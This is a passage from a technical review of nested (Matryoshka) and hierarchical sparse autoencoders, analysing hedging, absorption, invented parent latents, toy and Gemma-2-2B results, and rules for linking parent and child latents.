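The average error falls from 0.100 at the true parent direction to 0.070 at this angle. The latent's error on the parent alone rises from 0 to about 0.08, but its error on the parent with the child falls from 1 to about 0.45. If the child is usually present (*a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3), the best angle is about 40°, so the latent is close to an even mixture of the parent and child directions.

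A sparsity penalty doesn't fix this. Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for these same probabilities with and without a penalty on the latent's value, and found the minimum in the same place. The child never occurs without the parent, so mixing it into the latent doesn't make the latent fire on any additional inputs. If the child sometimes occurs alone, mixing it in causes extra firing, and a strong enough penalty can prevent the mixing. If the two features occur together less often than chance, the latent mixes in a negative amount of the second one, and the penalty again has no effect.

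The derivation leaves out the decoder bias. Including it makes little difference here, changing the best angle to 19° and the error to 0.069. The bias matters more when features are independent. In an experiment with two such features, Chanin and colleagues found that the latent learned one of them cleanly, while the bias took on the direction of the other, with a magnitude equal to that feature's frequency.

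In a nested dictionary, the outer level can limit the tilt. Add one outer latent, and let β be the weight of the inner error relative to the full error. The outer latent can correct what the inner one leaves over when the child is present. It can't also correct the parent alone, because that would require a negative value. The loss is then

$$(1+\beta)\, a \sin^2\theta + \beta\, b\,(1 - \sin 2\theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \tan 2\theta = \frac{\beta}{1+\beta} \cdot \frac{2b}{a}$$

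Equal weights give an angle of about 9°. As β increases, the angle approaches the 17° of a latent trained alone. A second outer latent would return the angle to 17° at any weight, since it could correct the parent alone, but this would require one more active latent. Chanin and colleagues propose adjusting the weights of the levels to balance hedging against absorption.

This calculation also casts doubt on a theorem by Wang and colleagues. The theorem states that, under a condition that makes the true dictionary unique, minimising the loss over every prefix recovers the true features exactly, in order of frequency. The proof relies on a lemma that any dictionary with the lowest nested loss also has the lowest full reconstruction error. But tilting an inner latent slightly towards a feature that occurs alongside it lowers the inner error in proportion to the angle, while the full error rises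 only with the angle's square. A small enough tilt therefore lowers the nested loss, so the true dictionary doesn't minimise it. Even if the theorem held, it would order features by frequency, not generality.

Hedging is milder when a parent has many equally common children. Suppose the parent always appears with exactly one of *K* children, each as strong as the parent and perpendicular to everything else. The best single latent points along the average activation, which is the parent plus 1/*K* of every child. That direction is 30° from the parent's with three children and less than 6° with a hundred. A broad category with many varied members is therefore the best case for a nested dictionary.

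The outer latents in this example must supply each child minus the average child, so siblings point partly away from one another, with a cosine similarity of −1/(*K* − 1). *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports this kind of negative similarity between siblings in a Matryoshka SAE trained on an artificial tree.

We can't tell from the activations here whether the tilt is a mistake, because the parent plus one child is exactly the same vector as the average activation plus that child's difference from the average. If the smallest level does hold the parent's direction, as *HiPACE* assumes, firing a child's latent lowers the loss whenever the square of the child's strength is greater than the penalty per active latent.

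### When there is no parent

The same arithmetic can also produce a parent that the network doesn't have. Suppose a network represents "rain" and "wind" with perpendicular unit vectors *r* and *w*, and has no separate feature for weather. Rain occurs alone on 10% of inputs, wind alone on 10% and both on 10%, so neither implies the other.

For a single inner latent at angle θ from *r* towards *w*, the average error is

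$$E(\theta) = 0.2 - 0.1 \sin 2\theta$$

A latent for rain alone leaves an error of 0.2. The minimum is at 45°, where the latent points along $(r+w)/\sqrt{2}$ and the error is 0.1. Two outer latents, $(r-w)/\sqrt{2}$ and its opposite, then complete the reconstruction:

| Input | Inner latent $(r+w)/\sqrt{2}$ | Outer latent $(r-w)/\sqrt{2}$ | Outer latent $(w-r)/\sqrt{2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain alone | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
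| Wind alone | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Rain and wind | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |

In each row, multiplying the directions by these values and adding the results gives the exact activation. In the first row, for example, the two wind components cancel and leave *r*.

The inner latent fires on rain, on wind and most strongly on storms, so someone labelling it might reasonably call it "bad weather". Its apparent children are "rain without wind" and "wind without rain". They never fire without it, so the activation coverage (the share of inputs activating the child that also activate the parent) is 100%. The network has only two features, and neither is more general than the other, even though the latents look like an excellent small hierarchy.

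The label describes the data correctly, since there is rain or wind whenever the inner latent fires, but concluding that the network has a "bad weather" feature would be a mistake. An auditor could make the same mistake with two kinds of misconduct that often appear in the same documents.

Sparsity offers some protection against the invented hierarchy in this case, because that hierarchy uses more active latents. The table compares three dictionaries that all reconstruct the activations perfectly at the outer level.

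| Dictionary | Inner error | Average active latents | Inner error plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain; wind | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 + 0.4λ |
| Rain alone; wind alone; both together | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 + 0.3λ |
| Invented parent with two children | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 + 0.5λ |

With a penalty of λ per active latent in the full dictionary, the invented parent has the lowest loss of the three when λ is below 0.5. By comparison, encoding a lone feature removes an error of 1, so it lowers the loss whenever λ is below 1. If the loss also applies the penalty separately at the inner level, the limit for the invented parent falls to 0.25. When the penalty is high enough to rule out the invented parent, the dictionary with a separate latent for each combination has the lowest loss, so the faithful dictionary never does. A TopK rule that allows two latents per input doesn't rule out the invented parent either,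 because none of the three dictionaries uses more than two on any input.

A decoder bias narrows the gap, but the invented parent still leaves a smaller inner error (0.10) than the rain latent (0.16).

Full reconstruction error can't distinguish these dictionaries, because it is zero for all of them. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that sparse codes are generally not unique unless the dictionary meets certain conditions, such as having no two directions that are very similar or nearly opposite. It adds that researchers know little about whether SAEs learn such dictionaries. The invented hierarchy violates the condition on directions, because its two outer latents are exact opposites. Nearly opposite siblings could therefore be a warning sign that a parent is invented, but they don't prove it, because a real parent with two mutually exclusive children also produces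 them.

### What each design guarantees

Other designs build more of the hierarchy into the dictionary. Some of their properties hold for any data, and training only encourages the rest.

| Design | Holds for any data | Encouraged by training |
|---|---|---|
| Flat TopK SAE | At most *k* latents fire per input | Low error with those latents |
| Nested number of active latents | The latents in a smaller budget are also in every larger one | Low error at each budget |
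| Nested dictionary | Each level contains all the levels inside it | Low error at each level |
| H-SAE | A child fires only if its parent does, and each parent has at most one active child | Low error with and without the children |
| Tree SAE | A latent fires only if all its ancestors do | Low error at each depth |
| Matching-pursuit SAE | Each step leaves a remainder perpendicular to the latent just chosen, and the error never rises | Low error after the last step |

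Each level of a nested dictionary contains the smaller levels by definition, but the nesting guarantees little else. Any outer latent can fire when every inner latent is inactive.

The hierarchical SAE (H-SAE) of Muchane and colleagues assigns each child latent to a parent in advance, so it needs no separate linking rule. A top-level encoder keeps the 32 strongest parent latents for each activation vector. Each parent has its own small SAE, which has 16 or 64 child latents and works in a space of only four or eight dimensions. The small SAE runs only if its parent is active, and it keeps only the strongest child. The reconstruction is the sum of the active parents' directions and their children's contributions.

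The limit of one active child reflects the idea that a concept takes one value at a time, as a dog has one breed. This fits less well when several children can apply at once. Each child also belongs permanently to one parent. In the paper's example, a "Bay Area" latent has a child for "Stanford". If the dictionary also had a parent for universities, it would need a second "Stanford" latent under that parent.

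This gating guarantees complete activation coverage, but it does not make the parent meaningful. A parent could be just a switch that turns on a useful group of children. To address this risk, Muchane and colleagues added a loss term that penalizes the reconstruction error of the parents alone. Its weight is 0.1, compared with 1 for the full reconstruction, so the pressure on parents to be good summaries is much weaker than in a standard Matryoshka SAE.

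The **Tree SAE** by Cao and colleagues allows more than two levels. Each latent has one assigned parent, which is either a latent in an earlier layer or an imaginary root that is always on. The design sets a latent's value to zero if its parent is inactive, so a latent can be active only when all its ancestors are. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors after each layer, which makes it a Matryoshka loss with fixed prefixes and gated latents.

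Unlike the H-SAE, the Tree SAE can reassign children to different parents during training. It scores each parent by the total training loss on the inputs where that parent fires, and gives more children to parents with higher scores. For example, if two parents score 12 and 4 and there are four children to distribute, the first gets three and the second gets one. The method can move only children that haven't fired for 10 million tokens. Halfway through training, it attaches any that are still inactive to the root.

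The number of children therefore depends mainly on where reconstruction error remains. A parent with many children may represent a concept with many kinds, or it may just fire often and leave a lot of reconstruction error, so the tree's shape doesn't reliably show how many distinctions the network makes.

Cao and colleagues say that their loss and gating mathematically guarantee that a parent's direction aligns well with its child's concept. Their proof applies to one parent and one child, only on inputs where the child's concept is present, and assumes that the two decoder directions are nearly perpendicular. They acknowledge that trained Tree SAEs still contain pairs that fail their alignment test. Even a valid guarantee would not be enough, as the "bad weather" latent shows. It has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both rain and wind, and its children fire only when it does.

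**Matching-pursuit SAE.** *From Flat to Hierarchical* changes the encoder instead of the loss. The encoder picks latents one at a time rather than computing them all at once. At each step, it picks the latent whose direction best matches what remains of the activation vector, then subtracts that latent's contribution. This is meant to recover hierarchies in which directions at different levels are perpendicular but sibling directions may overlap.

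Each step leaves a remainder perpendicular to the latent just chosen, but not necessarily to earlier ones. For example, if two latents have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the input is (1, 0.4), the first latent matches better, with a score of 1 against 0.92. Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.4), which is perpendicular to the first direction. The second latent then contributes 0.32 and leaves about (−0.19, 0.14), which is perpendicular to the second direction but no longer to the first. This second step reduces the squared error from 0.16 to about 0.06, and no further step can raise it. The paper reports that remainders in trained models are often nearly perpendicular to all the latents chosen so far.

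The method also doesn't guarantee that the encoder picks general latents first. The encoder starts with the best match, so if the dictionary contains a latent for the sum of "female name" and "Lily", it picks that one for Lily, which leaves nothing to explain. The paper states that the method assumes each activation can be explained step by step with features that are perpendicular across levels. It warns that this assumption may fit flat, entangled or categorical structure poorly.

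None of these guaranteed properties is evidence about a network. Even in an H-SAE trained on random noise, every child would fire only with its parent. Complete activation coverage is therefore certain whether or not the network has a hierarchy.

Results that could have turned out differently are better evidence. For instance, gating could have made reconstruction much worse if few latents in the activations had suitable parents. Cao and colleagues report many silent latents, which they attribute to the rigid structure, but their Tree SAE still reconstructs GPT-2's activations better than a flat TopK SAE or a Matryoshka SAE with the same number of latents. This suggests that the activations contain many patterns that occur only within broader ones. It doesn't show that the broader patterns are features of the network, because the invented "bad weather" hierarchy satisfies the same gating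 rule and reconstructs its inputs perfectly.

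## What nested dictionaries recover in toy data and language models

Reconstruction error can't distinguish a real parent from an invented one. Researchers can tell them apart when they generate the activations themselves, because they then know the true features. Artificial data is also a fair test of nested dictionaries, because each activation is a sum of feature directions, as the method assumes.

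### Small trees with known parents

Bussmann and colleagues built a tree of 20 on-or-off features, each with its own direction in a 20-dimensional space. A child feature could occur only with its parent. They trained a flat SAE and a nested SAE, each with 20 latents, on the resulting activations. The flat SAE showed absorption. In the nested SAE, the parents' latents kept firing, and each latent's direction matched one true feature and overlapped only slightly with the other features.

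This supports two steps in the argument that nesting reveals a hierarchy: sparsity training hides general features, and nesting removes the incentive to hide them. The comparison has a possible confound, because Bussmann and colleagues list an automatic adjustment towards the true average number of active features, about 1.23, only for the nested SAE. *From Flat to Hierarchical* mostly removes this doubt, because its flat SAEs were also adjusted towards the true average and still showed absorption.

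That paper's results are less encouraging for the nested SAE. Its tree has 11 top-level features, three of which have three children each, and all 20 directions start out perpendicular. The paper shows four nested runs for this easy case and counts two as failed. Training ran for 15,000 steps instead of the original experiment's 40,000, which may explain some of the failures.

The experimenters then raised the cosine similarity between siblings (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. At 0.3, the nested SAE avoided absorption only occasionally, as it had when the siblings were perpendicular. At 0.6, it failed to reproduce the similarity between siblings, and at 0.9 every method did worse.

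The paper's main text gives a more favorable summary, based on medians over ten runs, in which the nested SAE tends to keep the levels apart but distorts relations within them. A median can look good even when nearly half the runs fail. Someone who trains a single dictionary on a language model has no list of true features to compare it with, so they can't easily tell whether their run failed.

We also can't tell from these trees whether nested training orders latents by generality or only by how much error they remove. In the second experiment, each parent with children is present on 20% of inputs, each child on 4%, and each of the eight childless top-level features on 5%. All features have the same typical strength. If the loss ranks features by frequency times squared strength, the childless top-level features come only just ahead of the children, and a latent's position is little guide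 to its level in the tree. A better test would include a child that outranks its own parent, which at these frequencies would require the child to be about 2.2 times as strong.

### Balancing hedging against absorption

Absorption subtracts part of a child's direction from the parent latent's encoder row, while hedging adds part of it. In their study of hedging, Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two errors cancel by multiplying the inner level's loss by a weight β. At β = 0 the SAE is flat, and at β = 1 it is a standard Matryoshka SAE.

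They tested this on one parent and three children with perpendicular directions. The parent was present on 25% of inputs, and when it was present, each child had a 15% chance of appearing. The inner level held a single latent. With β = 0, the parent's latent showed absorption. When only the inner loss shaped that latent (equivalent to an infinite β), it hedged towards all three children. The best weight was β = 0.25, where the errors nearly cancelled and the SAE came close to the true features. A standard Matryoshka SAE uses β = 1, which implies that it would hedge on this data.

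Chanin and colleagues started these SAEs at the correct solution to see whether training would move them away from it. The experiment therefore shows that a well-chosen weight keeps a dictionary near that solution, but not whether training would reach it from a random start.

The balance also depends on the children being equally common. When the group gave them probabilities of 2%, 20% and 50%, the best weight they could find by hand was about 0.17. With that weight, the parent's latent still hedged slightly towards the most common child and slightly absorbed the rarest. Children in real text are rarely equally common, so a single weight will probably leave many parents with both hedging and absorption. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent, but left that to later work.

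This counts against the claim that nesting adds no comparable distortion. The distortion was small at the best weight, but the researchers could find that weight only because they knew the ground truth.

### A larger artificial hierarchy

Real networks probably have far more features than dimensions, but none of these toy setups do. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees whose sibling features never occur together, and there are weaker correlations across the whole set. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that dictionaries for language models also have fewer latents than there are features.

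The Matryoshka SAE did best at finding the true features, although it reconstructed the activations poorly. Its latents' directions were the closest to the true ones, and the latents detected those features with an average F1 score of about 0.88. The lead generally held when the researchers varied tree depth and correlation strength. Still, classifiers trained directly on the activations with the true labels averaged 0.97, so the activations contained information about the features that even the best dictionary missed.

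The matching-pursuit SAE, which had recovered the small perpendicular tree exactly, gave the best reconstruction here but matched the true features poorly. As the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved but its match to the features got worse. Success on 20 features in 20 dimensions is therefore weak evidence that a method will work under superposition.

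This is the best evidence from artificial data in favour of nesting, but it concerns the average latent. The average can be high even when the outer level is faithful and the inner one is badly mixed. The benchmark also fills its trees from the top down in order of falling frequency, so a parent is always at least as common as its children. An SAE that sorted latents only by frequency would therefore appear to sort them by generality.

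The result may also depend on how researchers train and score the dictionaries. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran four designs on the same benchmark and ranked the Matryoshka SAE last. They found the closest latent to each true feature and averaged the cosine similarities:

| Design | 20 active latents | 100 active latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK (flat) | 0.64 | 0.83 |
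| JumpReLU (flat) | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK (flat) | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 |

BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents per input across a batch, not the number for each input, and JumpReLU learns a firing threshold for each latent.

Part of the disagreement could come from the scoring. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair each latent with a different true feature and average over the pairs, so a small dictionary isn't penalized for features it has no room for. Shi and colleagues note that recovery figures depend on the matching rule. Training could also matter, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many Matryoshka latents never fired when few were allowed to be active, and they added a correction at each level to reduce this. They didn't test the TopK design that came first in the other ranking.

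### Data with no hierarchy to find

All these tests check whether a nested dictionary finds a hierarchy that exists. Knowing what it finds when no hierarchy exists is just as important.

Korznikov and colleagues came close to testing this. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each feature present independently on 0.6% of inputs, so about 20 were present at a time. No feature was a parent or child of another. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, in line with the data. The Matryoshka SAE explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. Shi and colleagues put the share recovered at 0.03%, or about one feature in 3,200.

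A dictionary can reconstruct this well without the right directions because 3,200 directions are packed into a 100-dimensional space. Suppose 20 features are present, each at strength 1. The activation vector then has a length of about 4.5. Its projection is typically about 1 onto a present feature's direction, but about 1.5 onto the best-aligned of 3,200 unrelated random directions. The SAE can therefore lower its error by using directions that don't correspond to any feature.

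Korznikov and colleagues then varied the feature frequencies from about one input in 300,000 to one in 16. Explained variance was about 71%, and the Matryoshka SAE recovered between 7% and 9% of the features.

It isn't clear that nesting caused either failure. The flat BatchTopK SAE recovered only three of the 3,200 equally common features at a cosine similarity above 0.8, and JumpReLU also failed. The flat TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, and 43% when frequencies varied. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to its strict limit on the number of active latents for every input, which allows fewer alternative solutions. The experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs well without recovering the underlying features, but it provides little evidence about whether nesting creates spurious parent features.

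The contents of the inner levels would be much more informative, but Korznikov and colleagues scored the dictionary only as a whole, and no other published experiment seems to report them. A simple test would be to train a nested dictionary on these vectors, list the true features that activate each inner latent, and apply the usual rule for linking outer latents to inner ones. Every link would be false, because the data contain no parents. If the rule still produced a well-populated tree, a similar tree from a language model would be poor evidence of a hierarchy. If it produced almost no links, the rival account would be much weaker.

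When feature frequencies varied, the Matryoshka SAE recovered slightly more moderately frequent features than the flat designs did, but it missed some of the most frequent ones. The inner level should hold those most frequent features if each of its latents matches a single feature. Their absence suggests that some inner latents mixed several features, though other training failures could have the same effect.

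This test is easy for a nested dictionary to pass because the features are independent, so combining any particular pair in an inner latent has little benefit. A harder test would keep the correlations and remove only the parents, as in the example of rain and wind. The SynthSAEBench generator could supply such data because it lets users change the hierarchy and the correlations separately.

### From children's stories to Gemma-2-2B

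Researchers have no complete list of a trained network's features, so the evidence consists of examples and benchmark scores. The clearest example comes from the small model trained on children's stories, where a flat SAE's latent for female words stopped firing on "Lily". Bussmann and colleagues trained a nested SAE with 25,000 latents on the same model. It had a latent for female words in general, another that fired on female names without gaps, and separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue".

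This shows that a much larger dictionary can keep both the general pattern and the exceptions that had been narrowing it. It is weaker evidence that "female word" is a feature of the network. The main reason to expect such a feature was that it had appeared in a flat SAE with 300 latents. Like an inner level, that SAE was a small dictionary summarising many inputs, so both would tend to contain a "female word" latent even if it were only a convenient summary.

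In the larger test, Bussmann and colleagues compared their nested SAEs with six flat designs trained on the same middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and the same data. The table gives results for dictionaries with an average of 40 active latents per token.

| Measure | Flat (BatchTopK) | Nested |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on the first-letter task | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed to capture one first letter | 3 | 1 |
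| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The nested SAE reduced absorption on this task from 0.49 to 0.05, but explained two percentage points less variance. Feeding its reconstructions back into Gemma harmed next-word prediction about as little as using the flat SAEs' reconstructions, at least when more latents were active. The drop in absorption strongly supports the claim that ordinary sparsity training hides general features. In the cases counted as absorption, a classifier could read the first letter from the activations, so the information was present even though the flat dictionary's main latent did not show it.

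This doesn't show that inner latents in general are parents. The task covers 26 letters, while the innermost level has 2,048 latents. Even if that level held one faithful latent for every letter, the remaining latents, nearly 99% of the level, could be mixtures without changing the score. *HiPACE* makes a related distinction between whether a latent skips some members of a concept and whether the dictionary contains a latent aligned with the parent. The reported reduction in absorption concerns the first.

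Other benchmarks cover more concepts. In one, a classifier must use a single latent to answer a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether it is positive or contains a particular programming language. The nested SAE beat BatchTopK on the benchmark's 35 tasks at every sparsity level, and beat all the flat designs when few latents were active.

Two further tests measure how cleanly a dictionary isolates a concept. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which every nurse is female. The experimenters switch off the gender latents and check whether the classifier gets better at identifying the profession. In targeted probe perturbation, they switch off the latents for one class and check that only the classifier for that class gets worse. The nested SAE did considerably better than every flat design on both tests.

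These results are useful for finding or removing a labelled concept. But the interventions change the output of a classifier that the experimenters attached to the activations, so they don't measure whether Gemma's own later layers use the concept. The tests also don't depend on the order of the latents, because they used the whole dictionary. A latent for "nurse" helps the score equally whether it is in the innermost level or the outermost.

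Bussmann and colleagues also found that nested latents share less information with one another. They trained a second, smaller SAE to reconstruct the decoder directions of the first. This smaller SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions of the largest flat dictionary, but 42% for the nested one. This fits with less absorption, since an absorbing latent contains a copy of its parent's direction. Such a dictionary should be easier for people to read, but nested and BatchTopK latents scored similarly on an automatic test of how well a short description predicts each latent's activity.

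The advantage disappeared in models trained to play chess and Othello, where researchers can check latents against many relevant features defined from the state of the board. The nested SAE represented those features about as well as the flat designs when few latents were active, and slightly worse when many were. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the chess model's small activation vectors may explain the decline. It may also be that nesting helps mainly where general and specific concepts overlap, since the piece on one square doesn't usually imply anything about another square.

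### Hedging in real dictionaries

The first-letter task can reveal gaps in a parent latent but isn't designed to detect parts of other features mixed into it. To look for hedging in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new latents to a trained flat SAE, then continued training both it and an unextended copy. If an old latent had mixed in part of a feature that the dictionary had no room for, it should lose that part once a new latent covers the feature. They measured how far the old decoder directions shifted along the new ones and subtracted the shift expected along random directions.

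Dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer hedged far more than larger ones, but every dictionary hedged to some extent, even at 65,536. In one case, the group added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and it responded to web-page code that loads style sheets. The old latent that lost the most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that links a page to several kinds of file, including style sheets. Before the addition, the "rel" latent had combined the general concept with part of the direction for one of its common uses.

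These measurements come from flat SAEs, which are only roughly analogous to inner levels because the outer levels' losses also shape an inner latent and can limit its tilt. Bussmann and colleagues found that inner levels explained less variance than separately trained flat SAEs of the same size and sparsity, so an inner level isn't equivalent to a small flat SAE. But the innermost level of their Gemma dictionary has 2,048 latents, well within the range where flat SAEs hedged heavily. Together with the toy results, this makes it likely that nesting adds comparable distortion.

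### What choosing a setting by benchmark implies

If the inner levels hedge, giving them less weight should help. Chanin and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B with nested SAEs of 32,768 latents, the first 128 of which formed the innermost level. They set the weight of the outermost level to 1 and multiplied it by a constant at each step inwards. A multiplier of 0 gives a flat SAE, and 1 gives the standard nested one. At 0.75, the innermost of the five levels has a weight of about 0.32.

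Chanin and colleagues trained ten SAEs from different random starts for each multiplier. A multiplier of around 0.75 gave better results than either the flat or the standard nested SAE on targeted probe perturbation, feature splitting and single-latent classification, and absorption stayed low. Results on spurious correlation removal were better at higher multipliers. They expected this test to measure the same thing as targeted probe perturbation, and write that they do not fully understand the discrepancy.

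Bussmann and colleagues had already tried something close to both ends of this range. One variant weighted each level by the number of latents it adds, which made absorption worse. For their standard five levels, this weighting would give the innermost level about 6% of the outermost level's weight, roughly the same as a multiplier of 0.5. Another variant stopped the outer levels' losses from influencing the inner latents. Absorption improved when few latents were active, but single-latent classification and spurious correlation removal got worse. This would be expected if the inner latents had less absorption but more hedging, as they did in the toy with infinite β.

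These benchmarks measure how well latents match concepts that people chose and labelled, such as first letters, professions and parts of speech, so tuning on them favours dictionaries that fit human categories. A tree that looks sensible to people is then weaker evidence that the network's own features are organised the same way. Tuning wouldn't cause this problem if the benchmark measured how closely the inner latents match the network's general features, because the best-scoring setting would then be the most faithful one.

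Chanin and colleagues added the parts-of-speech test because classes such as determiners and plural nouns are very general, so a nested SAE should learn them in its earliest levels. But the test uses the best latent from any level, so a good score shows that some latent detects the class, not that nested training placed it in an early level. Recording the level of each best latent would test the ordering directly.

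The number of levels is also a choice. Bussmann and colleagues compared three, five and ten. With three levels, Gemma made better predictions from the dictionary's reconstructions, but there was more absorption. Ten levels slightly reduced absorption but made predictions and automatic descriptions worse. They chose five as a reasonable balance and concluded that the exact number isn't critical. The five levels of the published dictionary therefore don't correspond to five levels of abstraction discovered in Gemma.

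Gemma's weights are the same whichever setting a researcher picks, so general concepts that belong to the network should still appear after reasonable changes to the loss. To check this directly, someone could take the dictionaries from the multiplier experiment and match their 128 innermost latents across the ten random starts, then across neighbouring multipliers such as 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The published comparison reports how much the benchmark scores vary between runs, but two dictionaries can score equally well with different latents. If most of the innermost latents recurred, the exact multiplier would matter little to the claim that Gemma has those general concepts. If many changed while the scores stayed level, several different hierarchies would score about equally well, and a good score couldn't show which of them, if any, was Gemma's.

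## How parent-child links are drawn and scored

Researchers use different rules to turn a nested dictionary's ordered latents into a tree, and most of these rules link latents that fire on the same inputs. The rules measure this overlap differently, and one dictionary can yield several hundred linked latents under one rule and none under another.

### Rules for drawing a link

The simplest rule uses activation coverage. For a possible parent *p* and child *c*, with values $f_p(x)$ and $f_c(x)$ on input *x*, coverage is

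$$\text{cov}(p, c) = \frac{\#\{x : f_p(x) > 0 \text{ and } f_c(x) > 0\}}{\#\{x : f_c(x) > 0\}}$$

where # counts inputs. The rule draws a link when coverage is above a threshold, such as 0.9. Any value above zero counts as firing, so a parent that barely fires counts as much as one at full strength. The invented "bad weather" latent has perfect coverage, because it fires whenever "rain without wind" or "wind without rain" does.

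Masked cosine similarity compares the latents' values as well. "Masked" means that only some inputs count, here those on which the child fires:

$$\text{MCS}(p, c) = \frac{\sum_{x:\, f_c(x) > 0} f_p(x)\, f_c(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_{x:\, f_c(x) > 0} f_p(x)^2}\; \sqrt{\sum_{x:\, f_c(x) > 0} f_c(x)^2}}$$

In the original version, Bricken and colleagues calculated the similarity twice, once over each latent's inputs, and kept the larger value. This measure has no direction, so it can't distinguish parent from child. Bussmann and colleagues used only the child's inputs, multiplied the similarity by the child's maximum value divided by the parent's, and drew a link if the result was above 0.6. The similarity between "bad weather" and either of its children is 1, but the parent fires twice as strongly on storms, so the scaling halves the score to 0.5 and no link is drawn.

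If the values are only on or off, the formula reduces to the square root of coverage. A threshold of 0.6 would then allow a link even when the parent is inactive for nearly two thirds of its child's firings. Cao and colleagues compared four versions, with and without scaling and with on-off or graded values. They judged each version by how many of the resulting links met their own stricter definition. The unscaled on-off version did best, and the scaled graded one did worst at every sparsity level.

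Bussmann and colleagues used their rule to link latents across separately trained SAEs of increasing size. When a latent had several qualifying parents, they kept only the strongest link, which made the trees easier to read but hid some of the overlap. They warn against treating the trees as a comprehensive picture of the model's structure.

A third rule weights each of the child's firings by its strength. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, applied it to a Matryoshka SAE trained on CLIP's vectors for small patches of an image:

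$$C(p, c) = \frac{\sum_{x:\, f_p(x) > 0,\, f_c(x) > 0} f_c(x)}{\sum_{x:\, f_c(x) > 0} f_c(x)}$$

Suppose the parent is missing on half of the child's inputs, but the child fires only a tenth as strongly there as on the other half. Plain coverage is 0.5, while the score weighted by the child's strength is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The weighting reduces the penalty for a missing parent where the child fires weakly, but it ignores how strongly the parent fires.

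Wittenmayer and colleagues used patches because whole-image data would link things that merely appear in the same scene, such as cows and fields. After inspecting the resulting hierarchies, they set the threshold at 0.75, the lowest value that avoided spurious children. This is a reasonable way to make a useful tool, but it means the tree looks sensible partly because of how the threshold was chosen.

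Grandien and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.9 and added several cleaning steps. They discarded latents active on fewer than 20 of 500,000 images, top-level parents with fewer than five descendants, and latents with more than about 300 children. Their last step, transitive reduction, removes any direct link that a longer path already implies. For example, if "birds" links to "chickens" and "chickens" links to "hens", it removes the direct link from "birds" to "hens". Both links in the invented weather family score a perfect 1, above the 0.9 threshold, and only the five-descendant minimum removes them.

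Paths in the cleaned graph can also mislead. Suppose a "birds" latent fires 90% of the time that a "chickens" latent does, and "chickens" fires every time a rare "hens" latent does. The "hens" firings could all fall in the 10% where "birds" doesn't fire. The graph would still place "hens" under "birds", even though that pair never met the rule for a link.

### Perfect coverage without a shared meaning

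Cao and colleagues show that two latents can pass the coverage test even when they are unrelated. In one of their examples, a latent in a four-layer Tree SAE trained on GPT-2 fires on 20% of tokens and has no clear meaning. Its direction lies close to the activations' first principal component. Under the coverage test, it counts as the parent of many rarer latents that have clear meanings.

The group attributes this to how often the latent fires, but that can't fully explain it. A latent active on 20% of tokens would cover only about 20% of an unrelated latent's firings by chance. Chance produces perfect coverage only when the unrelated latent fires very few times in the sample. The probability is $0.2^5$, or about 1 in 3,000, if it fires five times, and negligible if it fires twenty times.

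The Tree SAE's design is one likely cause. Its gating guarantees perfect coverage for every assigned child, whatever the child means, and its rule for assigning children favours parents that fire often. A latent that fires often but has no clear meaning can therefore collect many children, all with perfect coverage.

The pattern may also already exist in the activations. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma-2-2B. Removing the subspace these latents span and training a new SAE on what was left produced far fewer dense latents, so training alone doesn't explain them. Some track a token's position in the sentence or its part of speech. A latent that fired on most content words would cover "Monday" and "Republican" equally well, and both links would accurately describe firing without reflecting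 what the words mean.

Dense latents also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, one for each side of an axis. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives this from the training loss. When the sparsity penalty is small, a variable active on more than half of inputs gets two opposed latents, and a rarer one gets a single latent. If a specific latent is active only on inputs that lie on one side of such an axis, the dense latent for that side can cover all of them.

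Comparing assigned with unassigned children would show how much the gate contributes, because the gate affects only the assigned ones. Dividing coverage by the parent's own frequency would also help, because a fixed threshold doesn't adjust for chance. Perfect coverage is five times the chance level for a parent that fires on 20% of tokens, but a hundred times for one that fires on 1%.

False links can come from weak activations as well as from density. In a two-layer Tree SAE, Cao and colleagues found a latent that fires mainly on expressions of time, such as "today", "morning" and weekdays. Three of its children have perfect coverage. Two are specialised time latents, including one for Monday, but the third fires on "Republican" and "Democrat", words on which the time latent is also active, though very weakly.

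The gate may explain this case as well. A child of the time latent can learn only from tokens on which that latent fires, including those where it fires weakly and by accident. If those tokens include party names that the dictionary reconstructs badly, the child can lower the loss by specialising in those names.

Gating can't explain every false link, because the same group found an unrelated child with coverage of 0.98 in an ordinary Matryoshka SAE, which has no gate. In a flat TopK SAE, all five children they examined for one parent were related to it and had coverage above 0.98. Across 100 random parents in flat SAEs, children with higher coverage tended to have directions that fitted the parent better. Coverage is therefore informative on average, but we can't estimate how many links are false from a few chosen examples.

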